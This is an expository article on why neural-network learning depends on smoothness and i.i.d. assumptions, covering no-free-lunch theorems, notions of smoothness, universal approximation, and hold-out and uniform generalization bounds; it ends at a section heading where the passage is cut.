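# The smoothness and i.i.d. assumptions in neural-network learning

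## Learning a function from a finite set of examples

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a computer builds a function from a finite set of examples, each an input paired with its output. The inputs may be photographs and the outputs the names of the animals in them, or the inputs may be passages of text and the outputs the words that come next. People then use the function on inputs that were not among the examples. Two assumptions explain much of why this can succeed. The first is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar outputs. The second is that the training examples and the later inputs all come independently from a single probability distribution, which statisticians abbreviate to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

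A neural network is one kind of function that a computer can build in this way. It takes an input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. $f_\theta$ denotes the whole function, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants. Each setting of $\theta$ gives a different function, and training searches for a setting that brings $f_\theta$ close to the target function, the true relation between inputs and outputs. This is called function approximation.

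The search compares functions using a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$, which measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the correct output, or label, is $y$. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and squared loss is $(f(x)-y)^2$. Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss on the examples would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives no direction to move in, and classifiers are therefore trained on a smoother substitute.

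### Training loss, risk and the gap between them

Suppose the training set holds $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. The average training loss of a function $f$, also called its empirical risk, is

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

What a user cares about is the loss on inputs still to come. Let $P$ be the probability distribution that produces pairs of inputs and labels. The risk of $f$ is its average loss over that whole distribution:

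$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The generalisation gap is $R(f)-\hat R(f)$. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Supervised Learning* writes the risk as $R(f)=\hat R(f)+\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)$. Training reduces the first term, which can be computed from the examples. The second term depends on $P$, which the learner does not know.

A lookup table shows how training loss can differ from risk. The table stores every training pair, returns the stored label for any input it contains, and returns 0 for every other input. If no input appears with two different labels, the average training loss is zero, whatever the risk. Practitioners therefore keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set. The average loss on the test set estimates the risk if the test examples come from $P$, and it predicts performance in use only if the inputs there also come from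 $P$.

### Why the examples settle nothing about other inputs

A Boolean function on ten bits assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible inputs. If someone labels 100 of these inputs without error, each of the other 924 can still take either label. So $2^{924}$ Boolean functions, roughly $10^{278}$, agree with all 100 labels.

Changing a function's output on one of the 924 unseen inputs does not affect how well it fits the 100 examples. The functions that fit the examples therefore form pairs that differ only on that input, with one function assigning it 1 and the other 0. So exactly half of the fitting functions label the input 1. This holds for every unseen input, whatever the 100 labels are, and it would still hold for the last unseen input if the other 1,023 were labelled.

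Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of classifying bowls of oatmeal by three yes-or-no features. There are eight possible bowls and 256 ways to sort them into tasty and not tasty. Once six bowls have labels, four of those ways fit the labels. Any prediction about the last two bowls is entirely right under one of the four, half right under two and entirely wrong under one.

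With ten bits, any prediction for the 924 unseen inputs, however it was made, makes exactly $k$ errors on $\binom{924}{k}$ of the functions that fit the examples. The average is therefore 462 errors, and about 95 percent of these functions produce between 432 and 492. Fewer than one in a hundred million agree with the prediction on even 60 percent of the unseen inputs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

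Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave this kind of counting its general form, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A learning algorithm $A$, in his sense, is any rule that turns a training sample $S$ into a predictor $A(S)$. He scored algorithms by off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that do not occur in $S$. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald state, for two labels and zero-one loss, every algorithm satisfies

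$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim U}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim Q}\big[L_{\text{off}}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

Here $Q$ is a possible relation between inputs and labels, which gives the probability that each input's label is 1. The inner average is over the training samples that $Q$ could produce. The outer average is over all possible relations, drawn from the uniform distribution $U$, so that each input's probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The inputs may follow any distribution. Averaged this way, every algorithm does exactly as well as a coin toss on inputs it has not seen.

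The theorem's consequence for cross-validation attracted particular attention. Cross-validation is the routine practice of testing several candidate algorithms on held-out parts of the data and keeping the most accurate. The theorem implies that it performs the same on average as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the least accurate.

With only 1,024 inputs, leaving the seen ones out of the error rate makes a visible difference. A learner that memorised its 100 labels and guessed the rest would have an error rate of about 45 percent over all inputs, against 50 percent over the unseen ones. The difference is tiny for realistic problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 binary features, uniformly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million. The choice of loss matters more. In a 1995 working paper,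 Wolpert noted that under squared loss some algorithms have an advantage from the start. If the labels are random, for example, hedging by always answering ½ gives an average loss of ¼ without predicting the labels any better, while committing to 0 or 1 gives an average loss of ½.

The theorem's practical implications depend on the uniform average. Rao and colleagues, whose 1995 analysis Sterkenburg and Grünwald follow, showed that this average amounts to assuming that the label of each unseen input is a fair coin toss no matter how many examples have come before, so no algorithm can learn. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, responds that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and never proposed it as a description of reality. He claims that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the actual distribution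 of targets. He adds that observing that real targets are not uniformly distributed does not by itself favour any one algorithm, because a non-uniform distribution could just as well favour a rival.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he gives no reason for weighting all targets equally. They keep a weaker statement that doesn't average over targets, namely that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This rules out a universal learner but still allows algorithms that do well on the problems people have.

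Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide evidence about those problems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible. Of all the ways to fill in the 924 missing labels above, fewer than one in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the list of labels. A target drawn uniformly at random therefore almost certainly has no pattern that a short program could express.

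Labels in real datasets can often be compressed much more than random ones. A trained classifier assigns a probability to each label, and a standard coding scheme turns good probabilities into a short encoding of the labels. The total length is that of the encoding plus a description of the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues computed this total for two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for several tables of non-image data. For both image collections and most of the tables, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels, which lets them reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labelling with extremely high confidence.

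This alone would not answer Wolpert's point about alignment, because structured data might still suit some other algorithm better. The same paper therefore also tests which patterns networks are biased toward. In one experiment, convolutional networks, which are designed for real pictures, were trained on tabular data about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged into artificial images. The networks still predicted well, and an upper bound on their error, based on the compressibility of the trained network, came close to the error measured on test data. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 received number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability it gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the formula grew longer. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text containing simple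 sequences, but untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple binary sequences far more often than a uniform draw would.

So the regularities in real data and the inductive biases of networks do seem to overlap, and across more kinds of data than the designers of any one network had in mind. This reply is still empirical. It gives a reason to think that the uniform average is wrong for practical problems, but it does not identify which of several simple rules a network will learn when all of them fit the examples.

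### Inductive bias

When several functions fit the examples, a learner needs something besides the examples to choose among them. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. This is now usually called inductive bias, and the term does not imply unfairness or error. Without it, a learner would have no grounds for any prediction outside its training set.

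In older methods the bias is often easy to identify. Fitting a straight line, for example, rules out curves. Neural networks rule out very little, because a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, at least over a bounded range of inputs. *Foundations of Supervised Learning* stresses that networks with this universal approximation property still have an inductive bias, which determines which of the fitting functions training arrives at. Researchers disagree about the source of this bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald emphasise gradient descent, which tends to end at weight settings that are simple in some sense, for instance because small changes to the weights barely alter the predictions. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the bias mostly to the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, since networks can generalise well even when trained without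 gradients.

This uncertainty underlies a dispute over whether "function approximation" describes deep learning adequately. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis (2024) argues that it does, because training is curve fitting, and that one should ask how a network's outputs interpolate its data before comparing the network to an animal that someone has bred. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) instead describes a learner as trying to reconstruct an approximation of the program that generated its observations. The two views overlap, because every program computes some function, so a network that had found the right program would also be a good function approximator. But calling a network a function approximator doesn't specify how it computes its outputs, which may determine how it behaves far from the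 examples.

### What each assumption supplies

Smoothness is an assumption about the target that lets a learner infer the label of an unlabelled input from a labelled one nearby. In the ten-bit case, call two strings neighbours if they differ in a single bit. If neighbours usually share a label, the learner can guess an unseen string's label by copying that of a labelled neighbour. When 100 strings are chosen at random and labelled, about 64 percent of the 924 unseen strings have at least one labelled neighbour. Davis gives a more practical case, the 2013 program by Mnih and colleagues that learned to play Atari games. An earlier method stored the estimated value of each action in a table with one row per situation, which was useless for a game like Pong, where the exact positions and velocities almost never recur. Replacing the table with a network let the program act similarly in similar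 situations. Smoothness is a narrower assumption than low complexity. For example, the rule "label 1 if the number of ones is odd" is a very short program, but it gives every string a different label from all ten of its neighbours.

The i.i.d. assumption concerns where the examples come from, and it justifies using the sample to draw conclusions about the distribution. Under this assumption, the losses of a fixed function on the $n$ examples are independent draws of one random quantity whose mean is the risk, so their average approaches the risk as $n$ grows. If instead all 100 labelled strings began with 0, a predictor could fit every one of them, and its training loss would give no indication of its errors on the 512 strings that begin with 1.

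Representative sampling cannot replace an assumption about the target function. In Wolpert's theorem, the expected error on unseen inputs is one half even though the examples are i.i.d. With enough i.i.d. examples, a learner can detect that a function predicts no better than chance, but it cannot find a better one if the labels follow no pattern. Assuming smoothness alone is not enough either, because a labelled input is then informative only about nearby inputs. Smoothness helps little when the inputs met in use are far from all the labelled ones.

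## What it means for similar inputs to have similar outputs

The smoothness assumption, as usually stated, requires only continuity. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) note this in a footnote in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, adding that "smoothness" is just the customary term. Continuity alone doesn't help a learner, but stronger versions of the assumption limit how the target can vary near a labelled example.

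### Continuity, Lipschitz constants and higher orders

A function $f$ is continuous at $x$ if for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a distance $\delta>0$ such that $|f(x')-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ whenever $\|x'-x\|<\delta$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is, for now, straight-line distance. The definition sets no lower limit on $\delta$, so a continuous function can pass through every training point and take any value at any other point. Knowing only that the target is continuous therefore doesn't help a learner predict its value at a new point.

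Lipschitz continuity adds a speed limit. For some constant $L$ and all pairs of inputs,

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

and the smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. Now each example constrains its surroundings. If $L=2$ and an input has the label 5, the target at a distance of 0.1 must lie between 4.8 and 5.2. At a distance of 10 it can lie anywhere between −15 and 25, which is rarely useful. The learner has to know $L$ in advance, though. The steepest slope between two training examples shows that $L$ is at least that large, but no finite sample gives an upper limit.

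Class labels jump from 0 to 1, so whether they satisfy a Lipschitz condition depends on how far apart the classes are. If every input of one class lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from every input of the other, the labels have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\gamma$ on the inputs that occur. If the classes touch, no finite Lipschitz constant exists, and one has to apply the assumption to the probability of each label given the input instead.

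Higher orders of smoothness also restrict the derivatives. For $s=k+\alpha$, with $k$ a whole number and $0<\alpha\le1$, a function has Hölder smoothness of order $s$ if its partial derivatives up to order $k$ exist and are bounded, and each derivative $g$ of order $k$ satisfies $|g(x)-g(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|^{\alpha}$. Order 1 is the Lipschitz condition. At order 2, the slope can change only at a limited rate, so the error of a linear approximation from a known value and slope is at most a constant multiple of the squared distance. Orders below 1 are weaker than the Lipschitz condition. For example, the square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has order ½ but is not Lipschitz, because it is infinitely steep at 0.

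Sobolev smoothness of order $m$ replaces the worst case by an average. It requires the norm

$$\|f\|_{H^m}=\Big(\sum_{|\beta|\le m}\int |D^\beta f(x)|^2\,dx\Big)^{1/2}$$

to be finite, where $D^\beta f$ runs over $f$ and all its partial derivatives up to order $m$. An average can hide a narrow spike, and more easily in more dimensions. In $d$ dimensions a finite norm guarantees continuity only if $m>d/2$.

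### Average sensitivity for bit strings

Bit strings have no derivatives, and the Lipschitz constant does not help with them either. If the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ, every function with outputs 0 and 1 that is not constant has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, because somewhere a single flip changes its output. Average sensitivity counts how often this happens:

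$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{i: f(x^{(i)})\ne f(x)\}\big],$$

where $x$ is a uniformly random string of $n$ bits and $x^{(i)}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped.

The function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Parity, the earlier rule that labels a string 1 if its number of ones is odd, has the maximum, $n$. Majority lies in between. When $n$ is odd, flipping a bit changes the majority only if the margin is one vote and the bit is on the winning side. The average sensitivity is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. For 101 bits, it is 1 for the first-bit function, about 8 for majority, and 101 for parity.

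Dividing by $n$ gives the error rate of a learner that copies the label of a random neighbour: about 1 percent for the first bit, 8 percent for majority and 100 percent for parity. The same learner would be wrong half the time on a random labelling, so parity is less smooth than random labels. A learner that reversed the neighbour's label would predict parity perfectly, but it would be relying on an assumption other than smoothness.

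### The target, the network and the loss

Researchers apply "smooth" to three different functions: the target as a function of the input, the trained network as a function of the input, and the training loss as a function of the weights. Smoothness in one does not imply smoothness in another.

A model's loss can vary smoothly with its parameters even when its output changes sharply with its input, and the reverse is also possible. The squared loss of the one-weight model $f_\theta(x)=\theta\sin(1000x)$ is a parabola in $\theta$, which is easy for gradient descent to minimize, but the model's output can swing from $\theta$ to $-\theta$ when $x$ moves by about 0.003. A model that outputs $x$ when $\theta$ is positive and 0 otherwise varies gently with the input, but its loss jumps when $\theta$ crosses zero. The target and the trained predictor can also differ in how sharply they vary with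 the input. A lookup table built from a smooth target outputs 0 at every unseen input, and a slowly varying network cannot fit parity, which changes whenever a single input bit flips.

The smoothness assumption is a claim about the target function. A network's smoothness in its inputs is part of its inductive bias, and it improves predictions only where the target is smooth too. The smoothness of the loss affects how easily training finds good weights. Gradient descent also tends to end where small changes to the weights barely alter the predictions, but a further argument is needed to connect this to changes in the input.

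### Clusters and manifolds

Two other assumptions often appear alongside smoothness. Both come from semi-supervised learning, in which the learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The learner can use the unlabelled inputs to estimate how inputs are distributed, but this helps only if that distribution is related to the labels. Chapelle and colleagues warn that otherwise the extra data can make predictions worse.

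The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class, though a class may occupy several clusters. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through regions where inputs are rare. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits: a shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. They treat the assumption as a special case of a modified smoothness assumption, which requires close inputs to have close outputs only in densely populated regions. Two inputs far apart can then share a label if a chain of frequently occurring inputs links them. This works better for classes than for numerical outputs, where small changes along the chain can add up, and Chapelle and colleagues say the idea's usefulness for regression is less clear.

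The manifold assumption is that the inputs lie roughly on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input has coordinates. This alone doesn't constrain the target, but a learner can use it to measure distance along the surface. On a sheet rolled into a spiral, for example, two points on adjacent turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, so a target that varies slowly along the sheet may still differ greatly between them.

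### What the universal approximation theorem requires

The universal approximation theorem is often cited as the reason neural networks can learn. It concerns sums of the form

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

which are networks with one hidden layer of $N$ units. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took $\sigma$ to be any continuous function that goes to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. He proved that for every continuous target $f$ on the unit cube and every $\varepsilon>0$, some such sum satisfies $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point of the cube. His proof allows any number of units and weights of any size.

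Cybenko argued by contradiction. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function, a standard theorem would give a weighting of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others but not zero everywhere, under which every hidden unit integrates to zero. As the units are made steeper, they approach on-off indicators of half-spaces, so every half-space would also have total weight zero. But only a weighting that is zero everywhere has that property. The argument proves that a network exists without constructing one, and Petersen (2022) points out in *Neural Network Theory* that neither the theorem nor its proof indicates how large the network must be.

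Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the result to discontinuous units and to any closed and bounded set of inputs. Hornik (1991) showed that networks of sufficiently smooth units can also approximate the target's derivatives. For continuous units, one hidden layer suffices if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial (Hutter, *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*). A polynomial $\sigma$ fails because the network's output is then a polynomial of at most the same degree, however many units the network has.

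For a Lipschitz target on the interval from 0 to 1, a direct construction replaces the proof by contradiction:

1. Cut the interval into $N=\lceil L/\varepsilon\rceil$ equal cells, each at most $\varepsilon/L$ wide.
2. Within each cell, output the target's value at the left end. The target cannot move by more than $L\cdot\varepsilon/L=\varepsilon$ inside a cell, so this staircase is never off by more than $\varepsilon$.
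3. Build the staircase from $N$ hidden units, each of which switches from 0 to 1 at the left end of its cell. The output weight of each unit is the height of the step there.

With $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes 100 units. In more dimensions the cells become small cubes, and their number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The construction also works for any continuous target on a closed and bounded domain, because some cell width is always small enough, but without a Lipschitz constant we don't know what that width is.

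The guarantee depends on the target being continuous and its domain being bounded. If the target jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous network has to pass through the values in between, so near the jump it is wrong by at least about ½. Cybenko's result for classifiers therefore allows a set of badly approximated inputs, which can be made as small as desired, but the theorem does not specify where it lies. Hornik and colleagues allow exceptions that have small probability under a chosen input distribution but may be common under another. The domain must be bounded because a finite sum of Cybenko's units levels off in both directions along a line, so it cannot approximate a sine wave over the whole line. Beyond the right-hand end of the interval, the staircase network above keeps its last value, whatever the target does there.

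The theorem also does not cover learning. Building the staircase requires already knowing the target's value at every grid point. Hutter notes that a network with one hidden layer and $T$ units can match any $T$ training examples exactly, with no constraint on its outputs for other inputs. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and output. "Inadequate learning" must then include cases where a large network fits every training example but is wrong on new inputs.

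### Two smooth networks with the same training history

If continuity is too weak, one might hope that requiring a network to be infinitely differentiable would be enough. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that it is not. Let $F(w,z)$ be a network's output with weights $w$ on input $z$, and let $z_\star$ be a test input outside the training set. They define a second network,

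$$\tilde F(w,z)=F(w,z)+\psi(z)\,\phi(w).$$

Here $\psi$ is an infinitely differentiable bump function that equals zero at every training input but not at $z_\star$, and $\phi$ is an infinitely differentiable function of the weights whose value differs between the start and end of training. The added term is zero at every training input for all weights, so it does not affect the gradient. If the two networks start from the same weights, they therefore take the same training steps and have the same training loss throughout. But their predictions at $z_\star$ change by amounts that differ by $\psi(z_\star)\,[\phi(w(T))-\phi(w(0))]$, where $w(0)$ and $w(T)$ are the initial and final weights. Multiplying $\psi$ by a large enough constant can make this difference as large as we like.

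Litman and Guo present the theorem as proof that predicting test behaviour requires smoothness. But both networks are already smooth in the ordinary sense, so the theorem rules out only guarantees that rest on differentiability alone. They also prove, with no smoothness condition, that under squared loss the changes in a network's training outputs exactly determine the changes in its test outputs. The two results are compatible because the formula for the test changes uses the network's derivatives with respect to its weights at the test input, and these derivatives differ between $F$ and $\tilde F$.

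Their positive result needs a quantitative condition. Suppose the inputs lie on a closed and bounded manifold of dimension $d$, and the network has $m$ continuous derivatives in its input, with $m>d/2$. Let $h$ be the fill distance, the greatest distance from any point of the manifold to the nearest training input. Let $\Lambda_m$ be the Sobolev norm of order $m$, accumulated over training, of the output's sensitivity to the weights as a function of the input. The part of the test behaviour that the training outputs leave undetermined is then at most proportional to

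$$h^{\,m-d/2}\,\Lambda_m .$$

A rough calculation shows that this bound is consistent with the counterexample. A bump of height 1 that fits into a gap of width $h$ has derivatives of order $m$ of about $h^{-m}$, over a volume of about $h^d$, so its Sobolev norm is about $h^{d/2-m}$. Multiplying this by $h^{m-d/2}$ gives about 1, the height of the bump. The altered network's $\Lambda_m$ is finite but too large for the bound to rule out the disagreement. The condition needed in practice is therefore a limit on the size of $\Lambda_m$ relative to the spacing of the samples. The training losses are the same for both networks, so they cannot be used to check whether a network meets this condition.

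A related bound in the same paper covers the average error over the whole distribution. It adds the Sobolev norm of the difference between the initial network and the target, so the target must be smooth as well as the network. Litman and Guo remark that the bound on test behaviour is useful only when $m$ is much larger than $d$. On a 20-dimensional manifold with $m=11$, halving the bound requires about a million times as many examples. The result doesn't apply to networks that replace negative numbers with zero, because they have kinks and so lack even one continuous derivative.

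### Similar by what measure?

Every definition so far depends on a distance. Mey and Loog call "close" the important word in the smoothness assumption, and note that it can mean straight-line distance or something more sophisticated, such as counting two inputs as close if they belong to the same cluster. The choice can determine whether a target counts as smooth.

In modular addition, similar inputs can have very different outputs. The task is to compute $a+b$ and keep the remainder after division by 113, so $56+56$ gives 112 and $56+57$ gives 0, at opposite ends of the range. If the numbers are only symbols with no order, changing just one of them always changes the answer, so copying the answer from a pair that shares only one number is always wrong. Similarly, flipping one bit always changes parity, which is the sum of the bits modulo 2.

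In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and co-authors trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these and did badly on the rest, and only much later became accurate on the pairs it had not seen. By examining its weights, the researchers found that it had placed each number $a$ on a few circles, at the points

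$$\big(\cos(2\pi ka/113),\ \sin(2\pi ka/113)\big)$$

for several whole numbers $k$. It then combined the two inputs so that their angles added. In this representation the target is smooth, because turning one input by a small angle turns the answer by the same small angle. With $k=1$, the numbers 112 and 0 become neighbours. With $k=14$, the neighbours are numbers 8 apart, since $14\times8=112$ falls one step short of a full turn. Few people would have chosen that notion of similarity in advance.

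Later work also found circles, but the networks used them to do arithmetic in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that some networks trained on modular addition combine the points on the circles by another procedure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that several language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with an ordinary number line. The circles have periods such as 10, and numbers with the same last digit share a point on the period-10 circle.

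The right way to measure distance between sentences also depends on the task. "The bridge is safe for lorries" and "The bridge is not safe for lorries" differ by one word. A topic classifier should give them the same label, but a classifier that decides whether to send a lorry across should give them opposite labels. The lorry classifier should give "Heavy vehicles may cross here" the same label as the first sentence, though the two share almost no words. Counting differing words therefore works fairly well for classifying topics but poorly for deciding whether a lorry can cross. A representation that moved the two bridge sentences far apart, however, would make the topic labels less smooth.

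The smoothness assumption applies to a function together with a representation of its inputs. If the representation can be chosen freely, the assumption rules out no function, because representing each input by its correct output makes any target smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The assumption is therefore meaningful only when the representation is fixed without using the answers it will help predict. The transformer in the modular addition experiment met this condition, because it learned its circles from 30 percent of the pairs and used them to answer the rest correctly.

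## What independent and identical sampling guarantees

The i.i.d. assumption combines three conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

All examples, past and future, must come from one sample space, the set of input-label pairs that can occur. If a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, a photograph of an eleventh kind lies outside its sample space, and none of the ten answers is right. The examples must also follow one distribution over that space. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of training a language model on *The Wall Street Journal* and applying it to Twitter. Both are in English, but sentences that are common in one may be rare in the other. Finally, the examples must be independent, so that knowing some of them does not change the probabilities of the rest. For examples $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$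 from a distribution $P$, the conditions together mean that

$$\Pr(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(z_i).$$

The joint probability of independent samples is the product of their individual probabilities, and if the samples are also identically distributed, every factor uses the same distribution $P$. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are identically distributed, because each position is equally likely to hold any given card, but they are dependent, because a king in the first position makes a king in the second less likely. Tosses of ten differently weighted coins are independent but not identically distributed.

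### Exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability does not depend on the order of the examples. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because its joint probability is a product, and reordering the factors does not change it. But some exchangeable sequences are not independent. The standard example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and returns it together with another ball of the same colour. The sequence red, red, blue has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, and red, blue, red has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac24=\tfrac1{12}$. The draws are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many red balls it contains. They are not independent, because drawing a red ball first raises the probability that the second is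 red from ½ to ⅔.

De Finetti's theorem connects the two ideas. In any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, the probability of a particular run of $n$ results with $k$ ones is

$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

for some distribution $\mu$. The sequence behaves as if a random draw from $\mu$ had first fixed a probability $\theta$, and independent tosses of a coin with that bias had followed. For Pólya's urn $\mu$ is uniform, and with two reds and a blue the integral is again 1/12. The theorem extends to more general examples, with a randomly chosen distribution in place of $\theta$. It does require an infinite sequence. Two draws without replacement from a box with one red and one blue ball are exchangeable, but they always differ, which no mixture of independent tosses can reproduce.

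The share of red balls in a long run settles at that urn's own $\theta$, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Ten thousand draws from one urn are therefore good evidence about its next draws but no evidence about a second urn. Similarly, the patients of one hospital may be exchangeable with each other, and so informative about the hospital's next patient, while sharing features that patients elsewhere lack.

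### The hold-out bound

Suppose that a function $f$ is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, and that its loss always lies between 0 and 1. Let $Z_i$ be its loss on the $i$-th test item and $R$ its risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of the $Z_i$ can stray from $R$. Seldin's proof goes as follows:

1. For any $\lambda>0$, the average exceeds $R$ by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum(Z_i-R)}\ge e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. A non-negative quantity with mean $a$ reaches $b$ with probability at most $a/b$, so the probability of this event is at most $\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\sum(Z_i-R)}\big]/e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$.
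2. Because the losses are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations, $\prod_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(Z_i-R)}\big]$.
3. Each of these factors is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, whatever the distribution of the loss between 0 and 1.
4. The bound is now $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon}$. It is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

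Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the probability of a deviation of $\varepsilon$ or more either way is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5 percent with $n=10{,}000$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{20{,}000}}\approx0.0136.$$

With 95 percent confidence, accuracy measured on 10,000 test items therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value. This margin does not depend on the size of the network, the number of input coordinates or the smoothness of the target. Halving it takes four times as many items, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million. The inequality allows for the worst case. For a classifier with an error rate near 5 percent, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only about 0.4 points for 10,000 items.

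Step 2 relies on independence. Identical distribution makes the average of the test items' expected losses equal to the risk on future inputs. If the test items had different distributions, their average loss would still concentrate around the average of their expected losses, but that average might differ from the risk.

### Why the training sample needs a stronger bound

The proof fails for the training loss, because training uses the sample to choose $f$. Seldin compares this to giving each of many archers one trial shot and sending the best scorer to a competition. If enough poor archers take part, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

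The remedy is a uniform bound, which holds for all candidate functions at once and therefore also for the one that training selects. With $M$ candidates, the probability that at least one has a misleading sample average is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points, because it depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. Valiant (1984) defined learnability using guarantees of this type. Whatever the distribution, the learner must with high probability return a function with low error, and the number of examples it needs must grow at most polynomially as these requirements tighten. This definition became known as "probably approximately correct" learning.

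Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with infinite classes of functions in 1971. They observed that functions differ on a finite sample only in the labels they assign to it. Lines through the origin of a plane can split two points in all four possible ways, but three points in at most six of the eight. A version of their bound has larger constants and replaces $M$ with $m(2n)$, where $m(n)$ is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on $n$ points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Once $n$ exceeds it, $m(n)$ grows only polynomially, so the margin shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

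These bounds are useless for large networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions. With 50,000 examples, the formula above allows a gap of about 15, although the loss cannot exceed 1. A more careful count of the functions does not help. Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones, and standard image networks still learned to reproduce them. With ten equally likely random labels, the risk is 90 percent, so a bound that covers all the functions these networks can represent, under every distribution, must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points.

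A bound can be tighter if it treats the candidates unequally. What Seldin calls the Occam's razor bound gives each function a share of the allowed failure probability $\delta$ before anyone sees the sample, and functions with larger shares get narrower margins. If the shares favour short descriptions, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has a margin of about 19 points on 50,000 examples. Goldblum and colleagues' compressibility bounds, described earlier, use this idea. They give good guarantees only if training tends to find compressible functions, so they depend on the network's inductive bias as well as on i.i.d. sampling.

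### When examples depend on one another

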